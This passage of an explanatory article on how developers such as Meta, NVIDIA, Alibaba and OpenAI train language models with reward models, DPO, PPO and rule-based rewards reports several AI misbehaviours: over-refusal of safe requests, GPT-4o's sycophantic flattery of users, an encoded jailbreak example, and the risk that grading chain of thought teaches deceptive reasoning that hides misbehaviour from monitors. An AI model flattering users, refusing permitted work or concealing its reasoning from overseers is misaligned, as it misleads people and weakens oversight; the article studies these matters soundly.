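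For code and maths, Meta could use stricter checks. It generated about a million synthetic coding dialogues and ran the solutions through a parser, a style checker and unit tests written by the model. When a solution failed, the model tried to fix it. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but passed after correction. The checks mattered because training the 405-billion-parameter model on its own unchecked output didn't help and sometimes made it worse.

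Some responses mixed code with ordinary text and couldn't be run directly. For these, an earlier Llama 3 model gave one point for correct code and one for good style, and Meta kept only responses with both points. Benchmark scores fell at first because this filter removed too many of the hardest prompts. Meta then revised responses to some of those prompts until they earned both points.

For maths, Meta kept solutions that reached the right answer and trained additional reward models, which scored either the outcome or each step, to find bad reasoning. On the hardest problems, the step-level models also guided a search for a valid solution. So although Llama 3 had no RL loop, scalar reward models influenced much of the data it learned to imitate.

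### Nemotron-4 340B: a reward model inside the preference loss

NVIDIA made greater use of its reward model. Its *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes a recipe that used only about 20,000 human-annotated examples, half for SFT and half for the reward model and preference training. Models generated more than 98% of the data for SFT and preference training.

The reward model was a copy of the 340-billion-parameter base model with a new output layer. It learned to predict ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, rather than which of two responses was preferred. A weighted sum turned the five ratings into one score. NVIDIA found that predicting ratings was better than pairwise comparison at separating real helpfulness from length.

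NVIDIA first used the reward model to score synthetic dialogues for SFT and removed those below a threshold. It then used the model to rank responses and create preference pairs. Where a prompt had a known answer or a format that a Python program could check, NVIDIA used the answer or the program instead of the reward model.

In early versions of the dataset, NVIDIA prompted a language model to compare the responses. It ran each comparison twice, reversing the order of the responses the second time, and kept the pair only if both results agreed. The company switched to the reward model after comparing the two methods on RewardBench, which tests how often a judge picks the better response in pairs where the answer is already known. On difficult chat pairs, the reward model was right 87% of the time and the language-model judge 54%. The gap is partly due to the choice of judge, since GPT-4o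 scored 70.4% on the same category.

When NVIDIA ran DPO on 160,000 pairs, the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses kept falling, even when the chosen response was good. NVIDIA and Meta both addressed this problem by adding a term that trained the model to imitate the chosen response. NVIDIA also used the reward model to pick pairs with high-quality chosen responses.

After DPO came a new method, reward-aware preference optimization (RPO). DPO treats a narrow win and a wide win alike, and it can keep pushing down a rejected response that was almost as good as the chosen one. RPO instead tries to make the policy's implicit reward gap match the gap between the reward model's scores. Let $a$ be the policy's gap, calculated as in DPO, and $b$ the reward model's gap. Write $q=\sigma(a)$ and $p=\sigma(b)$ for the chances of the chosen response winning that these two gaps imply.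 The version that NVIDIA used has the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RPO}} = p\,\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\,\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

RPO penalises the policy when its gap between the chosen and rejected responses exceeds the reward model's, whereas DPO keeps rewarding a wider gap. For example, if the reward model scores the chosen response only 0.5 higher than the rejected one, the RPO loss is zero when the policy's gap is also 0.5. If the policy's gap grows to 2, the RPO loss rises to about 0.22, while the DPO loss falls from 0.47 to 0.13.

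NVIDIA ran three rounds of RPO on 300,000 pairs, starting each round from the previous round's model:

| Benchmark | What it tests | After SFT | After DPO | After one round of RPO | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | chat, judged by GPT-4 Turbo | 7.99 | 7.90 | 8.21 | 8.22 |
| MMLU | factual knowledge | 78.3 | 78.4 | 78.5 | 78.7 |
| GSM8K | school maths | 87.9 | 88.5 | 91.1 | 92.3 |
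| HumanEval | coding | 66.5 | 67.1 | 70.7 | 73.2 |
| IFEval | checkable instructions | 61.4 | 61.7 | 78.2 | 79.9 |

DPO had little effect, while the first round of RPO raised IFEval by 16.5 points. However, RPO also used nearly twice as many pairs and a looser quality filter, so the new loss may not explain the whole gain. The reward model never scored outputs in an online RL loop, but its scores went directly into the loss, which makes it harder to describe Nemotron-4 340B as a model that replaced reward modelling with DPO.

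### Qwen2 and Qwen2.5: from ranking pairs to scoring RL outputs

Alibaba also used DPO in two stages for Qwen2 (*Qwen2 Technical Report*, 2024). The first stage used a fixed set of preference pairs, some of which came from responses ranked by human annotators. For maths, the pairs contrasted solutions that reached the right answer with ones that didn't, and for code, tests separated good solutions from bad ones. Other pairs contrasted responses that followed a set of written principles with ones that broke them.

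In the second stage, the current policy generated several responses to each prompt. The reward model scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses became a new pair for DPO. The policy therefore learned from its own recent outputs, as in RL, but the reward model affected it only by determining which responses were paired and which of the two was preferred.

Alibaba's Qwen2.5 recipe, published in December 2024, kept DPO for the first stage but switched to GRPO for the second. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), the DPO stage covered maths, coding, logic and instruction-following, where correct answers exist but may be hard for a reward model to identify. The SFT model answered new prompts, and Alibaba checked the responses by matching answers and running code, then used those that passed as chosen responses and those that failed as rejected ones. After further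 human and automated review, this gave about 150,000 pairs.

Alibaba then used the reward model for qualities that a program can't easily check. It trained the model on pairs of responses labelled by people and by automated methods, using criteria such as truthfulness, helpfulness, conciseness and harmlessness. The responses came from models at different stages of SFT, DPO and RL, and Alibaba also added the DPO pairs. During GRPO, the policy generated eight responses to each prompt and the reward model scored them.

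Alibaba gave priority to prompts whose responses received widely varying scores. With GRPO, the policy learns nothing from a prompt if all eight responses receive the same score. The company applied RL only to short prompts, partly because few reward models gave useful scores for long ones, but it found that the model's answers to long prompts improved too.

Qwen2.5 used programs to label DPO pairs and a learned reward model for RL, the reverse of what later became common. Alibaba also used reward modelling, together with known answers, to select step-by-step maths solutions for SFT.

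| Recipe | Did the reward model select SFT data? | Did it rank pairs for DPO or RPO? | Did it score RL outputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | yes | no, people did | no RL loop |
| Nemotron-4 340B | yes | yes, except where answers or programs could decide | no RL loop, but its scores entered the RPO loss |
| Qwen2 | not reported | yes, in the second DPO stage | no, it only chose pairs |
| Qwen2.5 | yes, for maths | no, mainly programs did | yes, in GRPO |

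### Apple and Google kept reward models in the RL loop

Apple used a reward model to select data for its 2024 foundation models, choosing the best responses from a group of models trained in different ways, including with DPO. It later used the same reward model to score outputs during online RL. Google's Gemma 2 recipe was closer to InstructGPT's three steps. After SFT, Google trained the model with RL against a reward model about ten times the size of the policy.

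Google kept this approach for the next generation but added other rewards. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (early 2025) describes an RL stage that combined reward models trained on human feedback with program-checked rewards for running code and answering maths problems correctly. Google averaged the weights of several reward models into one, which can make the reward harder to exploit because errors the models don't share tend to cancel out.

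### Xu and colleagues: PPO, DPO and code tests

It was still unclear whether DPO or PPO worked better, other things being equal. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, began with a theoretical weakness in DPO. For example, a prompt might have three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model writes A and B half the time each and never writes C, and the only preference pair says that A is better than B. DPO's loss depends only on A and B, so it reaches its minimum whenever B has zero probability. A policy that writes A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time therefore minimizes the loss, even though nobody has judged C.

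PPO can't reach this policy because its KL penalty would be infinite for a response that has zero probability under the reference model. This is an extreme case, since real language models give every response at least a tiny probability, but it shows how DPO can move probability to responses outside the preference data without raising its loss.

The team then trained Llama 2 7B on a safety dataset. When DPO started from a model trained on general instructions, only 55.4% of its answers were safe, compared with 99.5% for PPO. SFT on the dataset's safe answers raised DPO's figure to 71.8%. The team also tried iterative DPO, in which the model wrote new responses and a reward model labelled them before each round. After four rounds, 99.9% of its answers were safe, but they were much less helpful than PPO's, scoring −2.96 compared with 1.69.

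On general dialogue, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers 42% of the time and ordinary DPO's 30%, with 28% ties. Iterative DPO narrowed the gap to 36% for PPO and 28% for DPO. Much, but not all, of DPO's disadvantage in these experiments seems to come from its fixed data.

The differences were largest in competitive programming, where the team used Code Llama 34B and rewarded programs that passed every test. The APPS results below are the share of problems solved by at least one of five programs. For CodeContest, each model wrote 1,000 programs per problem, tried them on public tests, and could then submit ten.

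| Training | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | APPS, competition | CodeContest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% | 15.2% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% | 22.4% |

Ordinary DPO scored zero on CodeContest, where it produced many meaningless snippets. But both PPO and iterative DPO learned from test results on these tasks, so the table is weak evidence on whether a learned reward model is useful. It better supports RL with verifiable rewards, which became much more popular over the following year.

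PPO's results also depended heavily on tuning. With a small batch of 64, it solved only 18.0% of the introductory APPS problems, fewer than half as many as the SFT model. Rescaling the advantages raised this to 38.1%, larger batches to 42.3%, and slowly updating the reference model to 44.4%. With the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama, even the tuned version did no better than SFT. A developer who tried PPO with poor settings could easily conclude that it didn't work.

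### Ivison and colleagues: the same preference pairs for both algorithms

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared DPO with PPO, which used a learned reward model. They started from the 13-billion-parameter SFT version of Tülu 2 and used five preference datasets. For each dataset, they trained one model with DPO, then trained a reward model on the same pairs and used it to train another model with PPO. They limited the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs and evaluated the models on 11 benchmarks.

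| Preference data | Source of the preferences | DPO average | PPO average |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | votes on a question-and-answer site | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | users comparing models | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | human annotators | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | language-model rankings | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 ratings | 61.0 | 62.2 |

The model scored 56.8 before preference training. PPO scored higher than DPO on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average, and the difference was statistically significant. But switching the data from Chatbot Arena to UltraFeedback raised the DPO score by 6.3 points, nine times the average gain from switching to PPO.

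PPO improved on DPO most consistently in coding, where it scored 2.9 points higher on average and did better on all five datasets. It scored 1.3 points higher on reasoning. It also scored 2.3 points higher on safety, but only because of Chatbot Arena, where DPO had made the model much less safe. Averaged over the other four datasets, PPO was slightly worse on safety. It was also 2.5 points worse on truthfulness. PPO models wrote out their reasoning on maths problems more often, which may explain part of the reasoning gain.

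Ivison and colleagues tested a 13-billion-parameter reward model and a 70-billion-parameter one in two ways. When each picked the best of 16 responses from the SFT model, the larger one raised the gain over plain SFT from 5.8 to 10.3 points. When each was used for PPO, the larger one raised the average score by only 0.6 points. GSM8K rose from 53% to 58%, but most other scores stayed about the same. This favours recipes like Llama 3's, since it suggests that a better reward model can help more when it selects responses than when it is used for PPO.

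The team repeated the comparison with Llama 3 8B. DPO scored 64.1, while PPO scored 64.9 with an 8-billion-parameter reward model and 65.8 with a 70-billion-parameter one. (One sentence in the paper says DPO did better, but the scores show the opposite.) When the team added more maths and coding prompts to the PPO run with the larger reward model, the average fell to 58.9, below the SFT model's 61.3.

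PPO and DPO had the same number of labelled pairs, but PPO also trained on new responses from the current policy and used more compute. DPO learned only from a fixed set of responses written by other models or people. The experiment therefore compares the two methods as people usually run them, and it can't separate how much of PPO's lead came from its loss and how much from the new responses.

### Why Meta could still prefer DPO

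Meta's recipe reduced the disadvantage that DPO had in these experiments. Meta collected new comparisons in each of the six rounds and used the latest ones for DPO, so the pairs came from models close to the one in training. Xu and colleagues found that their iterative version of DPO, which also used fresh responses, produced a much safer model than DPO on a fixed dataset. Llama 3 had already learned from its reward model through rejection sampling, so PPO may have had less to gain from the same scores.

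The IFEval result is plausible too. Ivison and colleagues found that longer PPO training raised AlpacaEval scores but lowered scores on IFEval and GSM8K. A policy can learn to write answers that a reward model scores highly while following exact instructions less closely. Meta may have seen this effect, or it may have used weaker PPO settings, but outsiders can't tell without its scores and settings.

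Cost was probably the stronger argument for DPO at this size. With 405 billion parameters, the weights alone take about 1.6 terabytes of memory for DPO and 3.2 terabytes for PPO, if PPO's reward and value networks are as large as the policy. The 13-billion-parameter experiments suggest that PPO would gain around one point, which might not justify the extra expense when the same money could pay for better preference data.

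The evidence for PPO is much stronger on difficult code problems, where a program can check the answer. Meta used such checks to build Llama 3's SFT data but didn't use them as rewards in RL.

### Llama 4 puts online RL before DPO

Meta changed this order for Llama 4, released in April 2025, to light SFT, then online RL, then light DPO. Meta said that too much SFT and DPO could restrict what the model explored during RL and reduce its accuracy, especially in reasoning, coding and maths.

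To keep the SFT stage small, Meta used earlier Llama models to rate the difficulty of the training examples and removed more than half of them as too easy. During RL, Meta alternated between training the model and using it to find prompts that were still moderately or very difficult. Last, it used DPO to address remaining problems with response quality.

DPO was the main preference-learning step in every round of Llama 3, but in Llama 4 it became a final corrective step. In its Llama 4 announcement, Meta explained how it chose prompts for RL but not what scored the responses. It is unclear whether online RL brought a scalar reward model back into Meta's training loop or relied mostly on programs that checked the answers.

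## OpenAI's rule-based rewards and later disclosures by closed developers

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell access to their strongest models without releasing the weights, and they publish much less about training than Meta or Alibaba did in 2024. OpenAI has been most specific about safety training. Since GPT-4, it has used language models to check responses against written rules and has used the results in reinforcement learning.

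### GPT-4's rule-based reward models

OpenAI trained GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, in the same three steps as InstructGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that this training made the model much safer, but that it still behaved badly on prompts the labellers' instructions hadn't covered well and had become too cautious, refusing some harmless requests.

To correct this, OpenAI added what it called rule-based reward models. These were GPT-4 itself, prompted to classify responses, whereas DeepSeek later used "rule-based" for rewards that a program computes. The classifier read the response, sometimes with the prompt, and a rubric written as a multiple-choice question. In a simple rubric, the options were a refusal in the desired style, a refusal in a poor style, a response with disallowed content, and a safe response that didn't refuse. A longer rubric had options lettered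 from A to R and separated refusals that gave reasons from those that didn't. OpenAI rewarded GPT-4 for refusing prompts known to request harmful content and for not refusing prompts known to be safe.

This reward was added to the reward model's score, and the two sometimes conflicted. OpenAI rewrote some of the reward model's training data to remove conflicts and calculated how much weight the classifier needed to override the reward model's unwanted preferences. It also used its models to turn harmful requests into harmless ones with very similar wording, then used the classifiers to make sure GPT-4 didn't refuse them.

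OpenAI also used GPT-4's judgements to train the reward model. To reduce hallucinations, it had GPT-4 answer a prompt, list any made-up statements in its answer and rewrite the answer without them. GPT-4 then checked the new answer, and OpenAI repeated the process up to five times if hallucinations remained. The original and corrected answers became a preference pair for the reward model.

GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. It also followed OpenAI's policies on sensitive requests, such as those for medical advice, 29% more often. These figures compare two models and cover all the safety changes together, so they don't show how much the classifiers contributed.

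### Turning a policy into true-or-false statements

OpenAI later compared a newer version of the method with human feedback. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, wanted to avoid collecting new human labels whenever a safety policy changed. Human labels could also teach the model annotators' mistakes. In one experiment, some annotators preferred responses to self-harm prompts that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not help users in other countries.

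The team wrote a simplified policy for erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. It assigned each kind of request one of three response types:

- **Hard refusal:** a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help, for example when someone asks for malware.
- **Soft refusal:** an empathetic reply that acknowledges the user's emotional state but declines, for example when someone asks for methods of self-harm.
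- **Comply:** a full answer, including to requests that mention harmful material for a legitimate purpose, such as classifying hateful text.

Mu and colleagues then broke the policy into 21 propositions, which are true-or-false statements about a response, such as that it contains a short apology, criticises the user's request, refers to a safety policy or includes disallowed content. They had found that language models were more accurate at judging narrow statements like these than at rating a whole response against a long policy.

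A grader model judged whether each proposition was true. Its prompt contained a description of the policy, a few examples, and an instruction to answer only "yes" or "no". The team used the probabilities of those two tokens to estimate how likely the proposition was to be true. They chose a grader fine-tuned only to be helpful because it was more precise at identifying disallowed content.

Researchers labelled 518 responses by hand and used them to improve the grader's prompts. The largest grader, similar in size to GPT-4, had an average accuracy of 93.6%. The next size down reached 74.8%, and the smallest only 43.8%, which is worse than guessing. Even the largest grader's accuracy varied by proposition. It was 99.6% for recognising threatening language but only 82.9% for judging whether a response fully complied with the request.

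The propositions also defined five classes of response, from "ideal" to "disallowed". An ideal hard refusal, for example, contains an apology and a statement of inability, and has none of the undesired traits. The team estimated the probability of each class by multiplying the probabilities of the relevant propositions, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. Including these class probabilities, the reward used 20 features for hard refusals, 23 for soft refusals and 18 for compliance.

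### Fitting the weights

During PPO, the policy received the sum of two rewards:

$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(p,c).$$

Here $p$ is the prompt and $c$ is the response. $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the score from a reward model trained on human comparisons of helpfulness that included no unsafe requests. Each $\phi_i$ is a probability from the grader, and $w_i$ is its weight.

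To find the weights, the team needed responses whose correct order they already knew, so they prompted a helpful-only model to write four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that called for a hard refusal, they might ask for one ideal refusal, two refusals with faults such as judgemental language, and one response with the disallowed content. The grader and other automated filters checked that each response had the intended traits. The policy determined the ranking, so nobody had to compare the responses.

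For each pair in which $c_a$ should rank above $c_b$, the loss was

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(p,c_b) - R_{\text{tot}}(p,c_a)\big).$$

The loss is zero once the better response scores at least 1 point higher. Fitting changes only the weights, not the reward model or the grader. Each response type has about 20 weights, so fitting takes a few minutes on a laptop. About 300 prompts per category seemed to be enough. An ordinary reward model, by contrast, has to learn the policy from comparisons, so changing the policy may require collecting new comparisons and training on them.

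This example uses invented numbers and only four propositions. A user asks for malware, and the policy writes one of three responses. The fitted weights are +0.5 for an apology, +1.0 for a statement of inability, −1.5 for judgemental language and −3.0 for disallowed content.

| Response | Apology | Inability | Judgemental | Disallowed | Rule-based reward | Reward model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
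| Brief, polite refusal | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.42 | 1.00 | 2.42 |
| Refusal that scolds the user | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.01 | −0.52 | 1.20 | 0.68 |
| Working malware | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.98 | −2.95 | 2.50 | −0.45 |

The reward model alone would rank the malware first because it was trained to reward helpfulness. Adding the rules reverses the order and puts each response more than 1 point above the next, so the fitting loss is zero for all three pairs. The real helpful-only reward model had a milder version of this problem. On prompts that called for a hard refusal, it didn't separate ideal refusals from bad ones or from disallowed content.

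The method also depends on classifying the request correctly. An automated system assigned each training prompt a response type, and people agreed with it on 85% of the prompts it labelled "comply". If the system labels a safe request as one to refuse, the rules reward a polite refusal.

### Safety and over-refusal

Mu and colleagues compared their method with two baselines, which were also trained with PPO. The helpful-only baseline used no safety data. For the human-feedback baseline, experienced annotators obtained four responses to each safety prompt and rated them from 1 to 7. These ratings made up about 1% of the reward model's data, and the ideal responses made up about 3% of the SFT data.

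Researchers on the team then judged the largest models' answers without knowing which model had produced them. The team also tested the models on two public datasets, using unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, and safe prompts with alarming words from XSTest, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

| Model | Safe answers, human evaluation | Safe requests not refused, human evaluation | F1 score | Safe answers on WildChat, judged by Llama Guard 2 | Requests not refused on XSTest |
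|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 | 85.7% | 100.0% |
| Human feedback | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 | 98.8% | 95.5% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 | 95.2% | 99.5% |

The human-feedback model was the safest but refused about 15% of the safe requests in the human evaluation. For example, it refused a request for the perfect strategy for stealing a base in baseball. The model trained with rule-based rewards answered it and refused only 3% of safe requests overall, but it gave some unsafe answers.

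The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the first two percentages. By this measure, rule-based rewards clearly beat human feedback, but they led the helpful-only model by only 1.3 points, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8. The safety percentage included answers to safe requests, which made up 283 of the 353 prompts, so even a model with no safety training scored well. The WildChat results are more informative about safety because all of those prompts were unsafe. On them, rule-based rewards scored 9.5 points higher than the helpful-only model according to Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, and 22 points higher according to OpenAI's moderation model.

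The change had little effect on general ability. The rule-based model scored 74.4% on MMLU, compared with 75.9% for the helpful-only model, and the two models scored about the same on three other benchmarks.

An earlier version of the human-feedback baseline refused every safe request in the evaluation. Only a third of the safe prompts had a low-ranked refusal among their example responses, so the reward model learned to score refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The team replaced one response to each safe prompt with a refusal, retrained the models and used the corrected version in the comparison. This suggests that some of the remaining over-refusal could also have come from how the data was designed, and that better-chosen human comparisons might have narrowed the gap.

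Rules need careful design too. The grader's prompts took several rounds of testing, and weights chosen by hand generally led to more over-refusal than fitted ones. But when researchers correct a grader prompt, the change applies to every response, whereas an error in human labelling can mean discarding data and collecting it again.

### What the rules replaced

The rules mainly replaced human safety labels. OpenAI kept the learned reward model in the RL loop, so this recipe didn't replace it even in the weakest sense of the word. The reward model alone scored ordinary prompts, while safety prompts were scored by the reward model and the rules together. The rules' weights were fitted to a particular reward model because they had to correct its preferences.

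The team also tried leaving out the reward model's score on safety prompts. With a smaller policy, this lowered the F1 score from 94.1 to 92.7 and slightly increased over-refusal. The difference is close to the margin of error, so the rules alone may have been nearly enough for these prompts. The experiment still used the reward model for all other prompts.

A reward model trained on human safety data had made the smaller model overcautious. Adding rules to that reward model reduced over-refusal by about 16 percentage points.

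Mu and colleagues warned that rules would be harder to write for subjective tasks, such as judging whether an essay is good. They suggested using rules for specific requirements, such as avoiding slang, and a reward model for qualities like coherence. OpenAI said in a post about the work, *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, that it had used the method since GPT-4, including for GPT-4o mini, and planned to keep using it. It didn't say which rules or weights its products used.

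Wang and Xiong (2025), in *AUTORULE*, extended the idea to general chat. They had DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, explain why one response in a pair was better, extracted rules from its reasoning and merged the duplicates. A small Llama 3 model then checked which rules each new response satisfied. They added the result to a learned reward model's score, as OpenAI had done. On the length-adjusted version of AlpacaEval 2.0, their 8-billion-parameter model won 21.6% of comparisons with GPT-4. The best baseline, which used the same reward model without the rules, won 16.8%. The checker also required answers to be concise, which may explain part of the gain on a length-adjusted test.

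### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI's o1 models, first released in September 2024, write a long chain of thought before answering. This let OpenAI use its safety policies in another way, by teaching the model to recall the relevant policy and reason about it before deciding how to respond. *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) describes the method, which needs no human-written responses.

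The first stage was SFT. OpenAI gave prompts to a reasoning model trained only for helpfulness, along with the safety policy for each type of request, and told it to cite the relevant parts of the policy in its reasoning. A second reasoning model, also given the policy, scored each result several times, and OpenAI used the lowest score because any single judgement might miss a problem. OpenAI then kept the high-scoring examples, removed the policy from their prompts and trained the model on the edited examples. The model therefore had to learn the policy well enough to recall it when the prompt didn't include it.

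In the second stage, RL, the judge again had the policy in its prompt and scored the model's answers to safety-related prompts. OpenAI added this score to its other rewards. The judge, which Guan and colleagues call a reward model, is a generative reward model. Because the policy is supplied only in the judge's prompt, OpenAI can revise it without retraining the judge on new comparisons.

Some prompts also came with a label for the ideal type of response, produced by people or models. OpenAI told the judge that "another AI" had concluded this type was ideal and asked whether it agreed. This let the judge use labels that might be wrong without having to follow them.

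Mu's grader answered many yes-or-no questions, and a fitted formula turned its answers into a reward. The new judge had a broader task. It read a detailed policy and gave one overall score for correctness, helpfulness and compliance. OpenAI probably considered this practical because reasoning models had become better at applying long instructions, although Guan and colleagues don't compare the two methods directly.

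OpenAI used the SFT stage for all of its o-series models, but added the judge's reward in RL only for o1 and o3-mini. The earlier o1-preview didn't have it. The results below are scores from 0 to 1:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting jailbreaks (StrongREJECT) | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Style of hard refusals | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Style of responses about self-harm | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
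| Style of medical, legal and similar advice | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. In one example, a user encoded a request for untraceable payment methods and told the model not to reveal the decoded text. The model decoded the request in its chain of thought, identified the policy that answering would break, and refused.

The score for responses about self-harm changed the most, rising from 0.01 for o1-preview to 0.92 for o1. The new RL reward is a plausible cause, because the judge could check each response against the detailed style guidelines. But the two models differed in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the reward's effect. The style scores measure agreement with OpenAI's own guidelines, which GPT-4o may not have been trained to follow.

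OpenAI continued to use deliberative alignment for o3 and o4-mini, released in April 2025.

### A new reward makes GPT-4o sycophantic

Later that month, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users, agree with their doubts and encourage anger or impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release. The episode led OpenAI to explain more about the rewards used to train its main chat model.

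OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it fine-tunes its models on responses written by people or existing models, then uses RL with several reward signals. These concern whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with its published guidelines and liked by users. The relative weights of the signals affect how the model behaves.

The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI also changed how it handled memory and recent data. Each change looked useful alone, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened its "primary reward signal", which had limited sycophancy. It thought the user ratings probably made sycophancy worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

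Changing only the weights in a weighted sum can reverse which answer scores higher, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.9 and user ratings 0.1, the honest answer wins by 0.76 to 0.63. With equal weights, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.60. OpenAI hasn't published the actual weights or said how it combined the scores.

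The new reward didn't reliably measure what was good for the people whose feedback it used, because a thumbs-up records only whether someone liked an answer at the time. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's pre-release tests didn't catch the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, and a small group of users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model. Users' approval had therefore influenced both the reward and the release decision, which made the decision a weak check on the reward. OpenAI later added sycophancy tests to its release process and said concerns about behaviour could block a release even when the metrics looked good.

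### Safe completions

With GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI changed what its safety rewards measured. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the new approach. OpenAI had largely trained earlier models to judge whether a request was safe to answer, which worked poorly for questions with both harmless and harmful uses. A full answer to a question about how a pathogen spreads, for example, could help someone planning an attack, but a refusal would fail a student who asked the same question.

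Safe-completion training instead bases the reward on the response. It penalises content that breaks the safety policy, more heavily for more serious violations, and rewards safe responses more the more helpful they are. A response can be helpful by answering directly, or by explaining what the model can't provide and offering a safe alternative. For example, the model might explain in general terms how a disease spreads but leave out laboratory instructions.

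This removes a weakness in Mu's method, which first decided whether to refuse or comply and then rewarded the matching type of response. A mistake at the first step led to the wrong reward. A safe completion can still earn a good reward when the user's purpose is unclear. But the judge has a harder task because it must decide how much detail is dangerous instead of checking for an apology or a refusal.

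### What the graders are allowed to read

In deliberative alignment, OpenAI gave its judge the chain of thought when selecting SFT examples but not when scoring responses in RL. Guan and colleagues hid the chain of thought during RL because rewarding a model for its reasoning might teach it to write deceptive reasoning that scored well. Developers also use the chain of thought to detect misbehaviour, which becomes harder if training teaches the model to leave out incriminating thoughts.

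OpenAI later found that it hadn't always followed this rule. Some of the model graders used to train its recent models had access to the chain of thought, according to *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* by Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences. In September 2026, OpenAI said that its automated graders do not have access to the chain of thought during RL.

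The incident also confirms that OpenAI used language models as graders in RL for recent models, but it doesn't show what share of the reward came from them or whether they were used alongside scalar reward models.

### Google and Anthropic

In its 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5, Google said it had increased the computing power for RL and focused on verifiable rewards and "model-based generative rewards". For safety training, it combined a reward model trained on human preferences with a critic, a prompted language model that graded responses against rubrics. Google therefore still used a learned reward model alongside the newer methods, as it did for Gemma 3. The report doesn't give the weights of these rewards or the tasks each one covered.

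Anthropic's approach began with Constitutional AI in 2022. A language model compared responses using written principles, such as choosing the less harmful one, and its choices helped train a reward model. OpenAI's rules were much more specific and were used directly in RL, whereas Anthropic's principles influenced the policy through the reward model. Mu and colleagues argued that converting rules into training data first can lose some of their detail.

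Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4 lists human feedback, Constitutional AI and training for particular character traits among its methods, but doesn't describe the rewards. In January 2026, the company published a new constitution for Claude, which describes the values and behaviour it wants. Anthropic said that Claude uses the constitution to create training data, including example conversations and rankings of possible responses. It didn't say whether the rankings are used to train a reward model, provide pairs for DPO or select examples for SFT. Anthropic also said that it uses RL to improve performance on tasks and to reinforce the character it wants Claude to have.

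### What remains undisclosed

The table covers only what the companies have said about rewards in RL, and what an outsider would still need to know.

| Model or method | Stated source of reward | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | reward model trained on human rankings, plus GPT-4 classifiers | weights and number of safety prompts |
| Mu and colleagues' experiments | helpful-only reward model, plus fitted rules | how closely OpenAI's products follow the experiments |
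| o1 and o3-mini | judge with the safety policy, plus other rewards | the other rewards |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | several signals, including user ratings | what the "primary reward signal" was |
| GPT-5 safe completions | scores for safety and helpfulness | rewards for most other tasks |
| Gemini 2.5 | verifiable rewards, generative rewards, a reward model and a critic | weights and division of tasks |
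| Claude | human and AI feedback, RL based partly on a constitution | form of the reward and where rankings enter |

Open recipes can suggest how to fill these gaps but can't confirm what OpenAI did. OpenAI probably used program checks to teach o1 maths and coding, since they suit those tasks and have worked for other developers, but it doesn't say so in the safety papers. The primary signal for GPT-4o may have been a scalar reward model like GPT-4's, a generative one or a mixture, and OpenAI's description fits all three.

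The companies also say little about work outside the RL loop. OpenAI describes how a judge filtered safety examples for o1, but not how it selected most of its other SFT data. Any of these companies could still be using a scalar reward model to filter responses or label pairs without reporting it publicly. The public documents show that learned reward models remained in the RL loop for GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5, but not whether they did for o1, GPT-5 and recent Claude models.

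## Tülu 3 and OLMo 3: DPO followed by verifiable rewards

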